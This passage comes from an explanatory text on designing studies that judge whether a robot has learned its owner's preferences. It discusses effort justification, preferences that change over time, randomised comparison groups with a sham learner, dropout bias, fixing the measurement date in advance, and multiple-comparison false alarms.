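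People may also defend what they have chosen. Effort justification would lead an owner who spent an afternoon teaching the robot to find reasons to like its habits, and someone who has paid for a television may decide that 8K never mattered much. The shoppers in the study by Liang and colleagues had spent nothing, so they could easily admit a mistake. People who had spent their own money might be more defensive or angrier, and the study can't show which. As a precaution, researchers can have teachers write down before the lesson what would count as a failure. At the follow-up, they can first ask whether any of those failures happened, then ask for a rating.

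The teacher's preferences can also change during the wait, although the theory of hindsight value assumes fixed preferences. An owner who bought a waterproof laptop in March might give a low rating to a robot that still takes the long way round, even if it learned January's lesson perfectly. To distinguish a changed preference from a failure to learn, researchers can ask the owner to judge the same set of paths in January and in March. A robot that does badly against the January answers never learned the preference. If it does well against those but badly against the March answers, it learned a preference that is now out of date and needs another lesson rather than a better learning method.

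### Comparison groups and fixed dates

A randomly assigned comparison group helps account for causes that affect everyone, such as a change in season or people's tendency to feel better some weeks after seeking advice. In a teaching study, the comparison group could live for a month with the sham learner described earlier, which learned from someone with different preferences.

The comparison does not remove every bias. If one method takes more effort to teach, its teachers may defend the result more strongly. Random assignment does not cancel this out because the extra effort is part of the method. Different dropout rates in the two groups can also bias the comparison, so researchers need to test for them. Luettgau and colleagues tested for this and found no evidence of a difference.

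Researchers also need to choose the date of the main measurement before they see any results. In the advice trial, a researcher free to choose afterwards might have used the ratings from straight after the conversation to report that discussing problems with AI lowers well-being, or the follow-up ratings to report that it makes no difference. Checking at several dates and reporting the most striking result also makes false alarms more likely. With four independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. It would be somewhat lower when the same people answer each time, but still above 5%.

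The right delay depends on how soon a mistake would show. For a television, a week after delivery may be enough. For the cup robot, the number of trips matters more than the number of days, so researchers could wait until the fiftieth trip after the laptop has moved, and have owners in both groups move their laptops to the same places.
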